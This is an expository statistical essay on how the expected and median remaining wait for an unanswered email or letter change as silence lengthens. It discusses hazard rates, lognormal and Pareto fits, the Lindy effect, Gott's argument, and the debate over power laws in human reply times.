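In words, after a long enough silence, a request is almost certain to stay unanswered for another hour, or another month, or any other fixed length of time. The theorem states that if the hazard has a limit as $t$ grows, then the following are equivalent:

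- The distribution is long-tailed.
- The hazard tends to zero.
- The expected further wait grows without bound.

If the hazard tends to zero, then so does the total hazard over any fixed stretch $s$, and the chance that the request stays open for that stretch tends to 1. This holds for every $s$, so the average remaining wait $m(t)$ eventually exceeds any bound. If the hazard instead tends to some $c > 0$, then from some point on it stays above $c/2$. From then on, $m(t)$ is at most $2/c$, the mean of an exponential wait with rate $c/2$.

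The lognormal and the Pareto both have hazards that tend to zero, so their expected remaining waits grow without bound. With a mixture of two exponentials, the expected remaining wait has an upper limit. Suppose half of all requests go to people who take 10 minutes on average to reply and half to people who take 10 hours, with a constant hazard in each group. The expected remaining wait is about 5 hours when the request is sent, and it rises toward 10 hours as the silence continues.

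The condition that the hazard has a limit matters for people who keep office hours. If someone's hazard is constant from nine to five and zero at night, it has no limit, because it drops to zero every evening and rises again every morning. The expected further wait rises and falls with the time of day but stays bounded.

### Measured examples

*Better Than New*, a chapter of a book on statistics, calculates the average remaining time from several kinds of data. In an experiment with 50 incandescent light bulbs, a new bulb lasted 1,414 hours on average, and one that had burned for 1,000 hours lasted another 495. People expect this pattern because filaments wear out. The average time remaining in a pregnancy also falls until about the 39th week, then hardly changes. It is 0.68 weeks at the start of week 39, 0.63 at the start of week 40 and 0.59 at the start of week 41.

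Survival after a diagnosis of glioblastoma, a brain cancer, follows the opposite pattern. Among 16,202 cases in American cancer registries, average survival from diagnosis was about 14 months. Patients who lived that long survived another 18 months on average, those who reached 32 months survived another 28 months, and those who reached five years survived another 35 months. The chapter also compares the data with fitted curves. A bell curve wrongly predicts that the remaining survival time drops quickly. A lognormal gets the shape about right for the first ten years but greatly overestimates the remaining time after that.

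### Further waits under the email fit

The *median further wait* is the additional time it takes for half of the requests still open to be answered. It is the value of $s$ that satisfies $S(t+s) = S(t)/2$. For example, 8.8% of requests are still open after one day and 4.4% after 2.44 days, so the median further wait after one day is 1.44 days.

| Silence so far | Expected further wait | Median further wait | Share of open requests answered within the expected further wait |
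|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19 hours | 47 minutes | 90% |
| 1 hour | 40 hours | 4 hours | 87% |
| 4 hours | 2.8 days | 10 hours | 86% |
| 12 hours | 4.8 days | 21 hours | 84% |
| 1 day | 7.0 days | 1.4 days | 83% |
| 1 week | 24 days | 6.7 days | 80% |

The mean and median remaining waits both rise a great deal, but at every stage the mean is several times the median. Calling the mean the "expected" wait is misleading, because at least four in five open requests get a reply sooner than that.

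The slowest requests raise the mean above the median. Of the requests still open after a day, the quicker half wait another 13 hours on average, and the slower half wait another 13.5 days. The mean is halfway between, at 7 days. The median is the boundary between the halves, so it stays the same whether the slowest requests take two weeks or two years.

The median is again the better guide for someone waiting for a single reply, but the mean is the right figure for totals. If 100 requests have each gone unanswered for a day and someone waits for every reply, the remaining waits will add up to about 700 days. The 50 requests answered soonest will account for only about 4% of that total. An organisation that pays for each day a task stands idle should therefore budget with the mean, even though few of its tasks will take that long.

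### When the mean misleads

The expected further wait is hard to estimate because it depends so heavily on the slowest requests. Under the email fit, about 1 in 100 of the requests still open after a day take longer than 90 days in total. Leaving those out lowers the expected further wait from 7.0 days to 4.6 days, but lowers the median only from 34.7 hours to 34.0 hours.

The choice of fit matters for the same reason, though less. Fitting the mean and standard deviation instead gives an expected further wait of 6.0 days after one day of waiting and 20 days after a week, with medians of 1.4 and 6.3 days.

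Estimating the mean directly from records, without any fitted curve, is no easier. The natural estimate is the average further wait of all the requests that were still open at time $t$. Hall and Wellner (2017), in *Estimation of Mean Residual Life*, show that for large samples its variance is approximately

$$\frac{\sigma^2(t)}{n(t)},$$

where $\sigma^2(t)$ is the variance of the further waits and $n(t)$ is the number of requests still open. As the silence gets longer, the numerator grows for heavy-tailed reply times and the denominator shrinks.

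If 10,000 requests followed the email fit exactly, about 170 would still be open after a week. Their further waits would have a standard deviation of roughly 150 days, so the estimated mean of 24 days would have a standard error of about 11 days. Their median would have a standard error of about one day. The light bulb data have the same problem on a small scale, because the average remaining life appears to rise between 1,700 and 2,000 hours only because one of the 50 bulbs lasted 2,568 hours.

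Records also cover a limited period, so they miss late replies. *Estimation of Heterogeneous Restricted Mean Survival Time Using Random Forest* splits the mean into a part from cases that finish within the longest possible observation period and a part from cases that finish later. Data from within that period can't determine the second part, however much there is. For heavy-tailed reply times, the second part can be most of the total, so an estimate of the mean depends largely on what the analyst assumes about the tail.

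If reply times follow a Pareto distribution with $\alpha \le 1$, the expected wait is infinite from the start and stays infinite however long one waits. The average of any finite list of reply times is finite, so one can't observe this directly, but the average tends to keep growing as more replies come in. The expected wait is also infinite if there is any chance that the reply never comes.

### Medians and capped means

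One remedy is to use the median. *The Median Residual Lifetime* argues that it has several advantages over the mean, and applies it to the duration of strikes. It exists for every Pareto distribution, including those with an infinite mean. Since $S$ falls as a power of $t$, a request open at time $t \ge x_m$ has a median further wait of

$$\left(2^{1/\alpha} - 1\right)t.$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the median further wait is $t$. Someone who has waited three hours has an even chance of getting the reply within the next three, although the expected further wait is infinite.

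The median doesn't reflect how long the slower half of the waits can be. Two recipients can have the same median even if one of them sometimes takes a month to reply. Other percentiles can help show the difference. Under the email fit, for example, a sender who has heard nothing for a day has a 17% chance of waiting more than another week (fourth column of the table).

The other remedy is to keep the average but cap each wait at a horizon. Medical statisticians call the version that starts at time zero the *restricted mean survival time*. Royston and Parmar (2013), in *Restricted mean survival time*, recommend it as a possible alternative to comparing hazards in clinical trials, and describe it as the area under the survival curve up to a chosen point. For a request that has already been open for a time $t$, with the further wait capped at $c$, the same idea gives

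$$E[\min(T - t,\, c) \mid T > t] = \frac{\int_t^{t+c} S(u)\,du}{S(t)}.$$

If the sender will wait at most one more day, the email fit gives an expected remaining wait of 4.4 hours on sending, 8.4 hours after an hour of silence, 18 hours after a day, and 22 hours, nearly the full day, after a week.

This average is always finite, and it needs no assumption about what happens after $t + c$. *An application of restricted mean survival time in a competing risks setting* gives that as the reason for the restriction, since the full mean requires extrapolation unless the survival curve reaches zero during follow-up. Leaving out replies that take longer than 90 days cut the expected further wait after a day by a third, but it changes the capped average by only a few minutes. The capped average can also include requests that never get a reply, by counting each as $c$. The median fails once such requests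 make up more than half of those still open, which happens after about 17 hours if 10% of requests are never answered.

A drawback of the capped mean is that it depends on the cap. Raising the cap from a day to a week increases the mean wait at the time of sending from 4.4 hours to 9.4, so a capped mean is meaningless without its cap. The natural choice of cap is when the sender would do something else anyway, such as phone the recipient.

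### Was the first estimate wrong?

Suppose a sender expects a reply in 19 hours, hears nothing for a day, and now expects to wait another seven days. Both estimates come from the same distribution of reply times, so the second does not correct an error in the first. The sender could have calculated it before sending the request.

The estimate of 19 hours was an average over quick and slow replies. Splitting it at any time $t$ gives

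$$E[T] = E[T \mid T \le t]\,\bigl(1 - S(t)\bigr) + \bigl(t + m(t)\bigr)\,S(t).$$

Under the email fit, 54% of requests have been answered within an hour, after 16 minutes on average. The other 46% will take 41.5 hours on average, counting the hour already spent. The average of these two figures, weighted by their shares, is the original 19 hours. After an hour, the sender's estimate of the total wait either falls sharply, because the reply has arrived, or roughly doubles. People notice the increases more because they stop forecasting once the reply arrives.

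The expected *total* wait can never fall during a silence, whatever the distribution. It is $t + m(t)$, and its slope is $1 + m'(t) = m(t)h(t)$, which cannot be negative. This is true even of light bulbs, which wear out as they burn. A bulb that has burned for 1,000 hours has an average total life of 1,495 hours, up from 1,414 when it was new. For email, unlike light bulbs, the expected total rises by more than an hour for every hour that passes, so the expected remaining wait rises as well.

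An estimate of 19 hours can still be wrong, but one slow reply is weak evidence of that, since the email fit implies that 9% of requests will be open after a day. Counting how many similar requests are still open after a day is a better test. If 30 out of 100 were, the curve would describe these recipients poorly, and all further waits calculated from it would need revising.

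## The Lindy effect, and whether replies follow it

Under the email fit, the expected further wait grows as the silence goes on. This is called the *Lindy effect*, after Lindy's, a delicatessen in New York. People use the name for two claims, and reply times could satisfy the weaker one without satisfying the stronger.

In the *broad sense*, the expected further wait grows with the time already elapsed, so $m(t)$ rises with $t$. In the *strict sense*, it grows in exact proportion:

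$$m(t) = p\,t \quad \text{for all } t \ge x_m,$$

where $p$ is a fixed positive number and $x_m$ is the shortest possible reply time. In the strict sense, someone who has waited a day should expect a further wait 24 times as long as someone who has waited an hour. In the broad sense, the further wait is merely longer.

### The strict sense requires a Pareto distribution

If $m(t) = pt$, then the slope of $m$ is $p$, and the relation $h = (1 + m')/m$ gives

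$$h(t) = \frac{1 + p}{p\,t} = \frac{1 + 1/p}{t}.$$

This is the hazard $\alpha/t$ of a Pareto distribution with $\alpha = 1 + 1/p$. The hazard determines the survival function, so no other distribution shows the Lindy effect in the strict sense. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) credits this result to *Lindy's Law* (Eliazar, 2017). *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) adapts the derivation to the question of how long signals from extraterrestrial technology might last.

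The best-known case is $p = 1$, in which the expected further wait equals the time elapsed. Then $\alpha = 2$, and the median further wait is $(\sqrt{2} - 1)t$, or about 0.41 times the time elapsed. Requests still open after ten hours wait another ten hours on average, but half get a reply within about four more hours and three quarters within ten. Using the average as a forecast therefore overestimates the wait for most requests.

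One could ask for the median to equal the time elapsed instead. If the median further wait is $qt$, the matching Pareto has $\alpha = \ln 2/\ln(1+q)$, so $q = 1$ gives $\alpha = 1$ and an infinite mean. The mean and the median can't both equal the time elapsed, and Ord notes that anyone who proposes a strict Lindy effect has to choose between them. (The median condition is also slightly looser. It allows some other curves, such as a Pareto with a small ripple that repeats whenever $t$ grows by a factor of $1+q$.)

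A strict Lindy effect can't start at the moment of sending, because a Pareto distribution has no replies before $x_m$ and the expected further wait falls until then. The closely related *Pareto distribution of the second kind* avoids this. Its survival function is $(1 + t/c)^{-\alpha}$, where $c$ is a fixed length of time. For $\alpha > 1$, its expected further wait is $(t+c)/(\alpha-1)$, which rises linearly from the start and is nearly proportional to $t$ once $t$ is much longer than $c$.

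### From comedians to books

The original version of the law was nearly the opposite of the modern one. In *Lindy's Law*, a column for *The New Republic*, Goldman (1964) described what the show-business regulars at Lindy's believed about television comedians. He wrote that a comedian's life expectancy was "proportional to the total amount of his exposure on the medium", but his examples suggest he meant that exposure shortens a career, presumably because a comedian has only so much material. A comedian who takes on a weekly or even a monthly programme has little chance of surviving the first season, while one who sticks to specials and guest appearances may last into old age. Ord says it is unclear whether Goldman was describing the same principle as later writers, and these examples suggest that he wasn't.

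The mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot adopted the name in *The Fractal Geometry of Nature* (1982) but reversed the relationship. In his version, a person's future output equals, on average, their output so far. This is the strict sense with $p = 1$, applied to the amount of work instead of time.

In *Antifragile* (2012), Nassim Taleb extended the idea to books, technologies and other things without a natural upper limit to their lifespan. He expects a book that has been in print for forty years to stay in print for another forty and, if it lasts ten more years, for another fifty after that. He also wrote that each further year "doubles the additional life expectancy", which contradicts the example, since ten years raise it by only a quarter. In the example, expected remaining life equals current age, but Taleb's stated claim is the broader one, and he treats this equality as a special case.

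Ord disagrees with Taleb's view that perishable things, such as people, do not show the Lindy effect. Many insects, frogs and rodents die at the highest rate when young, so their expected remaining life rises with age for a good part of their lives. Whether something shows the effect depends on how its hazard changes with age, not on whether it can wear out.

Eliazar analyzed the law mathematically. He called the growth of remaining life with age "anti-aging" and connected the law to two other power laws: Pareto's law, first proposed for incomes, and Zipf's law, which relates the size of things such as cities to their rank.

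### Gott's argument

The astrophysicist Richard Gott arrived at a similar-looking rule without using any data on lifetimes. He assumed that the present is a random moment in a thing's total life. The present then has a 50% chance of falling in the first half of that life, which would mean more time remains than has elapsed. It has a 95% chance of falling in the middle 95%, which would put the time remaining between 1/39 and 39 times the thing's current age.

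Gott first used the method when he visited the Berlin Wall in 1969. He predicted with 50% confidence that the wall would last between 2.66 and 24 more years, and it fell 20 years later. Ord also describes two larger tests. Of 44 Broadway plays that were running when Gott's paper appeared in 1993, 42 had closed by 2016, all within the 95% range. Of 313 world leaders in office on the same date, 94% left within the range.

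These successes are not evidence that plays or governments show the Lindy effect. Suppose someone predicts, at every moment of a wait, that it will last as long again. The prediction is too short during the first half of the wait and too long during the second, so it is too short exactly half of the time, whatever the distribution of waits. The same is true of human lives, as Ord points out, even though predicting twenty more years for a person of twenty is nearly always too low and predicting ninety more for a person of ninety is always too high.

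Under the email fit, predicting that the remaining wait will equal the wait so far gives too short an estimate for 77% of requests still open after an hour, 59% after a day, 49% after a week and 42% after 30 days. The estimate is reasonable at about a week but poor at an hour. A sender who has any records of reply times should use them instead.

Gott also gave a version that starts from complete ignorance of the lifespan $T$. It treats every order of magnitude of $T$ as equally likely, so the prior density is proportional to $1/T$. It then multiplies by another factor of $1/T$, because a random visitor is less likely to arrive at one particular age when the lifespan is longer. The result is a density proportional to $1/T^2$ for all lifespans longer than the present age, which is a Pareto distribution with $\alpha = 1$. The median remaining time therefore equals the present age. Ord notes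 that this result depends on knowing nothing else about the thing.

The second factor doesn't apply to someone who has been waiting since they sent the request, because they didn't arrive at a random moment. They were certain to see the four-hour mark of any wait longer than four hours, whether it would last five hours or five months. Without the extra factor, the density stays proportional to $1/T$, which has an infinite total and gives no usable estimate. To make one, the sender needs some knowledge of how people reply.

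### Ord's analysis of uncertain hazards

Ord's main contribution is to show that the broad effect can arise even if the hazard never falls, provided its level is uncertain. He starts from an old problem of Laplace's, in which someone draws balls from an urn with an unknown share of black ones, putting each ball back. If every share is equally likely at the start, then after $n$ white balls in a row the chance that the next is black is $1/(n+2)$. This chance falls as $n$ grows, even though the contents of the urn don't change, because each white ball is further evidence that black ones are rare.

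The same reasoning works in continuous time. Let the hazard be a constant $k$, with every value between 0 and some maximum $K$ equally likely. Averaging the exponential survival functions gives

$$S(t) = \frac{1}{K}\int_0^K e^{-kt}\,dk = \frac{1 - e^{-Kt}}{Kt}, \qquad h(t) = \frac{1}{t} - \frac{K}{e^{Kt} - 1}.$$

Suppose a sender knows only that a new correspondent's hazard is between 0 and $K = 6$ per hour. The effective hazard, which takes this uncertainty into account, is 3 per hour when the message is sent, just under 1 per hour after an hour, and 0.1 per hour after ten hours. Once $Kt$ is large, the survival function is close to $1/(Kt)$, a Pareto tail with $\alpha = 1$, and the median further wait is about as long as the time already elapsed.

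Ord then lets the hazard change over time, as $k\,t^{\beta}$, with $k$ again uncertain. The tail is now a power law with $\alpha = \beta + 1$. With $\beta = 1$, the hazard rises in proportion to time for every possible value of $k$, yet the expected further wait is close to the time elapsed. This is because a longer wait is stronger evidence that $k$ is small, which outweighs the rise in the hazard.

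The Lindy effect disappears if the hazard rises exponentially, as it does for people in later life. The effect also requires the uncertainty to include values of $k$ arbitrarily close to zero. For example, if a constant hazard can't be lower than 0.1 per hour, the expected further wait can never exceed ten hours.

Ord distinguishes an *empirical* Lindy effect, which appears in records of how long things lasted, from an *epistemic* one, which appears in a reasonable observer's estimates of how much longer they will last. Someone who knows the true distribution of lifetimes will find both effects or neither. For requests, records of reply times can test only the empirical effect.

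### Heavy tails with a falling wait

Ord also states that all heavy-tailed distributions show the Lindy effect in the broad sense. This holds if the hazard always falls and the mean is finite, and he introduces heavy tails through distributions with falling hazards. But many heavy-tailed distributions, like the Burr example above, have a hazard that rises at first, and their expected further wait can fall for a long time.

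For a lognormal with a median of 47 minutes and $\sigma = 0.5$, the expected further wait falls, as described in the previous section, until only a quarter of requests are still open. It returns to its starting value of 53 minutes about eight hours after sending, when between one and two requests in a million are still open. The distribution is formally heavy-tailed, but almost nobody waiting for a reply would see the Lindy effect.

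The Lindy effect usually sets in eventually, at the latest when the hazard starts to fall for good. For some heavy-tailed distributions, though, it never sets in permanently. For example, if a person never answers at night, the expected further wait shrinks during each night, even if the delays in working hours are heavy-tailed.

A weaker statement, that the expected further wait $m$ has no upper bound, is true of every heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean. To see why, let $G(t) = \int_t^\infty S(u)\,du$, where $S$ is the survival function. Then $m = G/S$ and $G' = -S$, so $G'/G = -1/m$. If $m$ never exceeded some value $M$, then $G$ would shrink at least as fast as $e^{-t/M}$. Since $S(t+1)$ is at most $G(t)$, $S$ would also shrink at least that fast, and the distribution would not be heavy-tailed.

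The reverse of Ord's statement, that the broad effect implies a heavy tail, is also false. The mixture of ten-minute and ten-hour repliers in the previous section shows the broad effect without a heavy tail.

In practice, one has to check how long the early phase lasts. *Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026) examined how long links in a knowledge graph (a database of facts) last before newer information replaces them. A lognormal fit the lifetimes better than a Weibull, and the hazard was falling over most of the observed range for every group of links. The email fit is an even clearer case. Its expected further wait rises almost from the moment of sending, so replies that follow this fit are Lindy in the broad sense.

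### Power laws in email and letters

Replies are also Lindy in the strict sense only if reply times follow a power law. The physicists who proposed a power law for reply times give the exponent of the density, not of the survival function. If the density is proportional to $t^{-a}$ with $a > 1$, the survival function is proportional to $t^{-(a-1)}$, so $\alpha = a - 1$.

In *The origin of bursts and heavy tails in human dynamics*, Barabási reported a density exponent of 1 for email replies and showed the reply times of one university user as an example. He explained the exponent with a model in which people deal with their most important tasks first.

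Oliveira and Barabási's *Human Dynamics* (2005) found a different exponent in the letters of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. The best fits were 1.45 ± 0.1 for Darwin and 1.47 ± 0.1 for Einstein, and they took the true value to be 3/2. Darwin sent 63% of his replies within ten days and Einstein 53%, but some took years. In October 1921, Einstein answered a letter from September 1920, explaining that he had been working through a large backlog of letters. As a rough check, a Pareto distribution with the fitted exponents and a shortest reply time of one day would give 65% within ten days for Darwin, which is close, and 66% for Einstein, which is clearly too high.

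These figures cover only answered letters. Darwin answered about 32% of the letters he received and Einstein about 24%, so most letters to them never got a reply. The longest delays are also doubtful, because Vázquez, Oliveira and colleagues, in *Modeling bursts and heavy tails in human dynamics*, counted the next letter to the same person as the reply. They note that many of the very late "replies" were instead written to renew a lost acquaintance. They found the same exponent in Sigmund Freud's letters, though the fit was less impressive.

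An exponent of exactly 1 can't describe a complete distribution. It puts equal numbers of replies into every tenfold range of times, so there would be as many between 1,000 and 10,000 hours as between one and ten, and the total would be infinite. Barabási and his colleagues later added an exponential cutoff, which gives

$$f(t) = \frac{A}{t}\,e^{-t/\tau_0},$$

where $A$ sets the height of the curve and $\tau_0$ is the time at which the cutoff takes hold. The hazard of this distribution falls towards $1/\tau_0$ instead of zero. The expected further wait therefore rises towards $\tau_0$ and never exceeds it, so email replies would be Lindy in the broad sense but with a ceiling.

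### The case for a lognormal

Stouffer, Malmgren and Amaral's *Comment on The origin of bursts and heavy tails in human dynamics* examines the same university records and concludes that a lognormal fits better than a power law. They looked at 760 users who had each sent at least ten replies. They started by assuming a 90% chance that the power law was right, and the data still overwhelmingly favoured the lognormal, even when the power law had to fit only a single tenfold range of times and the lognormal had to fit all of them.

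Their longer paper, *Log-normal statistics in e-mail communication patterns*, compared the power law and the lognormal on the reply times of 724 users, testing the power law only between 100 and 10,000 seconds. The comparison used the logarithm of the reply time, which is spread evenly over its range if the density is proportional to $1/t$ and follows a bell curve if the distribution is lognormal. They updated the odds one user at a time, and after 140 users the probability of the power law had dropped to practically zero.

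That probability shouldn't be taken literally, because the calculation treats the p-value of a goodness-of-fit test as the probability of the data under each model, which is a different quantity. The test also used a power law that stops abruptly at both ends, so it did not directly address the version with an exponential cutoff.

Barabási, Goh and Vázquez (2005), in their *Reply to Comment on "The origin of bursts and heavy tails in human dynamics"*, accepted that a lognormal may fit some users just as well as a power law. Both densities are $1/t$ multiplied by a correction, which is $e^{-t/\tau_0}$ for the power law and $e^{-(\ln t - \mu)^2/2\sigma^2}$ for the lognormal. The lognormal's correction changes slowly when $\sigma$ is large. In their view, a few months of email from one university were too little data to tell the two apart. They also dismissed the misfit at very short times as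 irrelevant to the tail, and asked what process would produce a lognormal. The process matters for explaining delays, but a sender who only wants to predict them can use a curve that fits without knowing its cause.

The email fit shows how easily one can mistake one curve for the other. On a plot with logarithmic axes, a power law is a straight line whose steepness is the exponent. The steepness of a lognormal density at time $t$ is

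$$1 + \frac{\ln t - \mu}{\sigma^2}.$$

The exponent is 1 at the median and 3/2 at the mean. For the email fit, it stays between 0.75 and 1.25 from about 9 minutes to nearly 4 hours, and reaches 3/2 at 19 hours. A researcher with a few hundred noisy reply times could easily find an exponent of 1 in the first few hours, and one who looked only at delays of around a day could find 3/2.

Blenn and Van Mieghem surveyed published power-law fits for human activity and found density exponents from 0.7 to 1.8, usually for times between a person's own actions rather than for replies. Some of these power laws may be artefacts of coarse timing. The times between new followers on Digg, a news-sharing site, fit a lognormal when measured in seconds. When Blenn and Van Mieghem grouped the same times by the hour, the rising part of the curve disappeared and a power law looked plausible. The timing of Darwin's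 and Einstein's letters is even coarser, since they carry only a date.

One exception to the lognormal pattern was the time between a Digg user's own additions of friends, which was compatible with a power law with exponent 1.53, at least above about a minute.

Later papers disagree about letters too. *On Universality in Human Correspondence Activity* (2009) modelled the sending of letters as bursts of activity at rates that vary over time. For Einstein, the data ruled out the model in only 2 of 54 periods. The model produces heavy tails but no power law, although it describes the gaps between letters sent, not the delays before replies. In contrast, *Hidden scaling patterns and universality in written communication* found that reply delays for letters, emails and text messages follow power laws with a cutoff and exponents near 3/2 when each delay is measured by the recipient's own activity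 instead of by the clock.

Møller, Rahe and colleagues (2026), in *Static heterogeneity generates apparent universality in first-passage bursty dynamics*, found an exponent close to 1 in a system without people: the intervals between molecules drifting under the tip of a microscope. The density of these intervals fell roughly as $1/t$ over about a hundredfold range, comparable to the range in the email data, before a cutoff. Their simulations suggest that the pattern arose because the molecules moved at different rates in different places, and that it held only over that range. A $1/t$ pattern over a limited range is therefore weak evidence of a true power law.

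### A test with the Yahoo data

The Yahoo data cover far more people than the university records, and the published shares allow a direct test of the Lindy effect in the strict sense. For a Pareto distribution, $-\ln[S(b)/S(a)]$ divided by $\ln(b/a)$ has the same value, $\alpha$, for every interval from $a$ to $b$.

| Interval after sending | $\alpha$ from the observed shares | Email fit |
|---|---|---|
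| 15 to 47 minutes | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| 47 to 164 minutes | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| 164 minutes to 1 day | more than 0.55 | 0.58 |

The value more than doubles over the first day, so these replies do not follow a single Pareto distribution. A Pareto distribution of the second kind fits little better. When fitted to the shares at 15 and 47 minutes, it predicts that 18% of requests will still be open after a day, but the observed share was under 10%.

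The density $1/t$ with an exponential cutoff is harder to rule out. Fitting it to the shares at 47 and 164 minutes puts the cutoff at 2.2 days. The curve then predicts that 66% of requests will still be open after 15 minutes and 8.5% after a day, which matches the data at least as well as the email fit does. On the first day's figures alone, Barabási and his colleagues were right that the two curves are hard to tell apart.

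The late replies distinguish the two curves. The curve with a cutoff has a mean of 7.3 hours and a standard deviation of about 18 hours, but the observed values were 19 hours and nearly 14 days. The email fit comes much closer to both. This favours a tail heavier than an exponential cutoff allows, but it isn't conclusive. Some of the latest "replies" may be unrelated emails that share a subject line. Barabási's claim was also about individuals, and pooling people with different cutoffs would produce a longer tail than most of them have individually. A more robust test would be the share of requests still open after a week, which is 1.7% under the email fit and 0.15% under the curve with a cutoff.

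### What depends on the answer

For a density exponent of 3/2 and no cutoff, $\alpha$ is 1/2. The mean wait is infinite, and the median further wait is $(2^2 - 1)t$, three times the time elapsed. The table gives further waits for this curve and the other two as multiples of the time elapsed.

| Silence so far | Email fit, expected | Email fit, median | Exponent 1 with a cutoff at 2.2 days, expected | Exponent 3/2, median |
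|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 40 | 4.0 | 14 | 3 |
| 1 day | 7.0 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 3 |
| 1 week | 3.5 | 1.0 | 0.26 | 3 |
| 30 days | 2.3 | 0.8 | 0.07 | 3 |

Under the email fit, the expected further wait keeps growing, but less than in proportion to the time elapsed. The ratio of the two falls to 1, the figure in Mandelbrot's version, only after about eight years, far beyond what the data can support. The popular rule that a wait will last as long again therefore greatly underestimates the expected further wait for an email, though it happens to give about the right median after a week.

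After a week of silence, the expected further wait is 24 days under the email fit and 1.8 days under the curve with a cutoff. With an exponent of 3/2, the expected further wait is infinite, although the median further wait is three weeks. Someone deciding whether to keep a project on hold would act very differently depending on which of the three models they used.

The choice of curve matters less for predicting the near future. After a day of silence, the chance of a reply in the next hour is 2.9% under the email fit, 4.1% with the cutoff and 2.0% with exponent 3/2. After a week, the chances are 0.6%, 2.3% and 0.3%, which differ more in proportion but are all low.

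## Why silence lowers the chance of an answer

A request that has gone unanswered for a day is much less likely to get a reply in the next hour than a new one, for three possible reasons. People who reply quickly may already have done so, so the requests still waiting are mostly with people who reply slowly. The request itself may have become less likely to get a reply, for instance because newer messages have pushed it down the inbox. Or it may be one that will never get a reply. Each of these can make the chance of a reply fall over time, but they call for different responses. A reminder can bring a forgotten message back to someone's attention, but it does little if that person is on holiday.

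### Sorting

Suppose a sender faces the same mixture of ten-minute and ten-hour repliers and doesn't know which of the two has the request. The quick person's hazard is always 6 per hour and the slow person's is always 0.1 per hour.

The chance that the request went to the quick person, given silence up to time $t$ in hours, is

$$\frac{e^{-6t}}{e^{-6t} + e^{-0.1t}}.$$

The hazard and the expected further wait are averages over the two people, weighted by this chance.

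| Silence so far | Chance that the recipient is the quick one | Hazard per hour | Expected further wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 3.05 | 5.1 hours |
| 10 minutes | 27% | 1.71 | 7.3 hours |
| 30 minutes | 5% | 0.39 | 9.5 hours |
| 1 hour | 0.3% | 0.12 | almost 10 hours |

The hazard falls by a factor of 26 within an hour, although neither person has become less likely to reply. It falls because of *sorting*. Requests to the quick person leave the pool as they are answered, so a growing share of those remaining are to the slow person. After an hour without a reply, the recipient is almost certainly the slow person, so further silence adds almost no information and the expected remaining wait levels off.

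*Theoretical Explanation of Observed Decreasing Failure Rate* (Proschan, 2000, reprinted from 1963) reports the same pattern in the air-conditioning systems of a fleet of jet aircraft. The pooled times between failures seemed to have a falling hazard, as if the equipment improved with use. But the times for each aircraft were exponential, which means the hazard was constant, and its size differed between aircraft. Proschan's explanation was that mixing constant hazards of different sizes always gives a falling one.

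One can see why by letting the individual hazards vary too. Let $h_i(t)$ be the hazard of recipient $i$, and let $w_i(t)$ be the share of the requests still waiting that went to that recipient. The pooled hazard is $h = \sum_i w_i h_i$. A recipient with an above-average hazard loses share at the rate $w_i' = -w_i(h_i - h)$, so

$$h'(t) = \sum_i w_i h_i'(t) \;-\; \sum_i w_i \bigl(h_i(t) - h(t)\bigr)^2.$$

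The first sum is the average change in the individual hazards. The second is the variance of the hazards among requests still waiting, which measures the effect of sorting. If the individual hazards are constant, the first sum is zero, and the pooled hazard falls for as long as the recipients differ.

Sorting can also hide a rise in each person's hazard. In the two-person example, the variance at the time of sending is 8.7, so the pooled hazard would fall at first even if each person's hazard were rising by 8 per hour every hour.

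With only two people, sorting soon ends and the tail isn't heavy, but with a continuous range of people sorting can continue indefinitely. If the hazards follow a gamma distribution, with density proportional to $\lambda^{\alpha-1}e^{-c\lambda}$, averaging the exponential survival functions gives the Pareto distribution of the second kind, as *The Median Residual Lifetime* notes. Sorting can therefore produce a heavy tail by itself, provided that some even slower people always remain. The same condition applies in Ord's analysis, where the sender was uncertain about a single person's hazard.

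### Differences within one person's replies

If sorting between people explained everything, each person's own replies would look exponential, as each aircraft's failures did. Kalman, Ravid and colleagues (2006) checked something close to this in *Pauses and Response Latencies*. They collected 15,815 email replies by Enron employees, 115,416 replies in a university's course forums and 40,072 answers on Google Answers, a site where people paid for answers. In all three collections, at least 80% of the replies took less than the average reply time.

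In an exponential distribution, which has a constant hazard, 63% of replies take less than the average time. Kalman and colleagues calculated this share separately for each of the 74 Enron employees with more than 50 replies. For 95% of the employees, at least 70% of replies took less than the employee's own average, and for 65% of them, at least 80% did. Five employees each sent more than 3% of their replies after ten times their own average. With a constant hazard, only about 1 reply in 22,000 would take that long. So the hazard also falls for most individuals.

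These figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the spread comes from differences between people. In a lognormal distribution, the share of replies that take less than the mean is $\Phi(\sigma/2)$. The share for all the Enron emails together was 86%, which corresponds to $\sigma \approx 2.2$. The typical employee's share was at least 80%, which corresponds to $\sigma$ of at least 1.7. The variance of the logarithm, $\sigma^2$, is the sum of a part within people and a part between them, so at least 60% or so was within people. (This assumes that each employee's replies are lognormal, which nobody seems to have checked for these data.)

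Knowing who the recipient is therefore weakens the effect of silence but does not remove it. For a person with a median of 47 minutes and $\sigma = 1.7$, the chance of a reply in the next hour falls from 56% on sending to about 6% after a day of silence. In the email fit, which pools everyone, it fell from 54% to 2.9%.

Vázquez and colleagues also argue that heavy tails arise within single individuals. Most of their evidence concerns the gaps between a person's own actions, such as sending emails or borrowing library books, so it applies less directly than Kalman's to a sender waiting for a reply.

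### Barabási's priority list

One reason for a person's replies to be so uneven is that some requests matter more to them than others. *The origin of bursts and heavy tails in human dynamics* turns this into a simple model:

1. A person has a list of $L$ tasks. Each has a priority $x$, drawn at random between 0 and 1.
2. At each step the person does one task. With probability $p$ it is the task with the highest priority, and otherwise it is one picked at random.
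3. The finished task leaves the list, and a new task with a random priority takes its place.

If $p$ is close to 0, the waiting times are exponential. If $p$ is close to 1, Barabási's simulations show a power law with a density exponent of 1, the value he reported for email. The exponent doesn't depend on the length of the list, and a list of two tasks is enough to produce it.

It is tempting to picture an unlucky request sinking down this list as more urgent ones pile up above it. But the list has a fixed length, so nothing can pile up. With two tasks, one can work out exactly what happens to a task that the person has already passed over once. It faces one new competitor at each step. With probability $p$ the person does the more important of the two, which is the old task if the newcomer's priority is below $x$. Otherwise the choice is a coin toss. The old task's chance at each step is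 therefore

$$p\,x + \frac{1-p}{2},$$

which doesn't depend on how long it has waited. The pooled chance falls only because the important tasks leave first. With $p = 0.99$, the person does 97% of tasks at the first opportunity. A task that they have passed over once has a 19% chance at the next step. After ten times the chance is 3.8%, and after a hundred times it is 1.1%.

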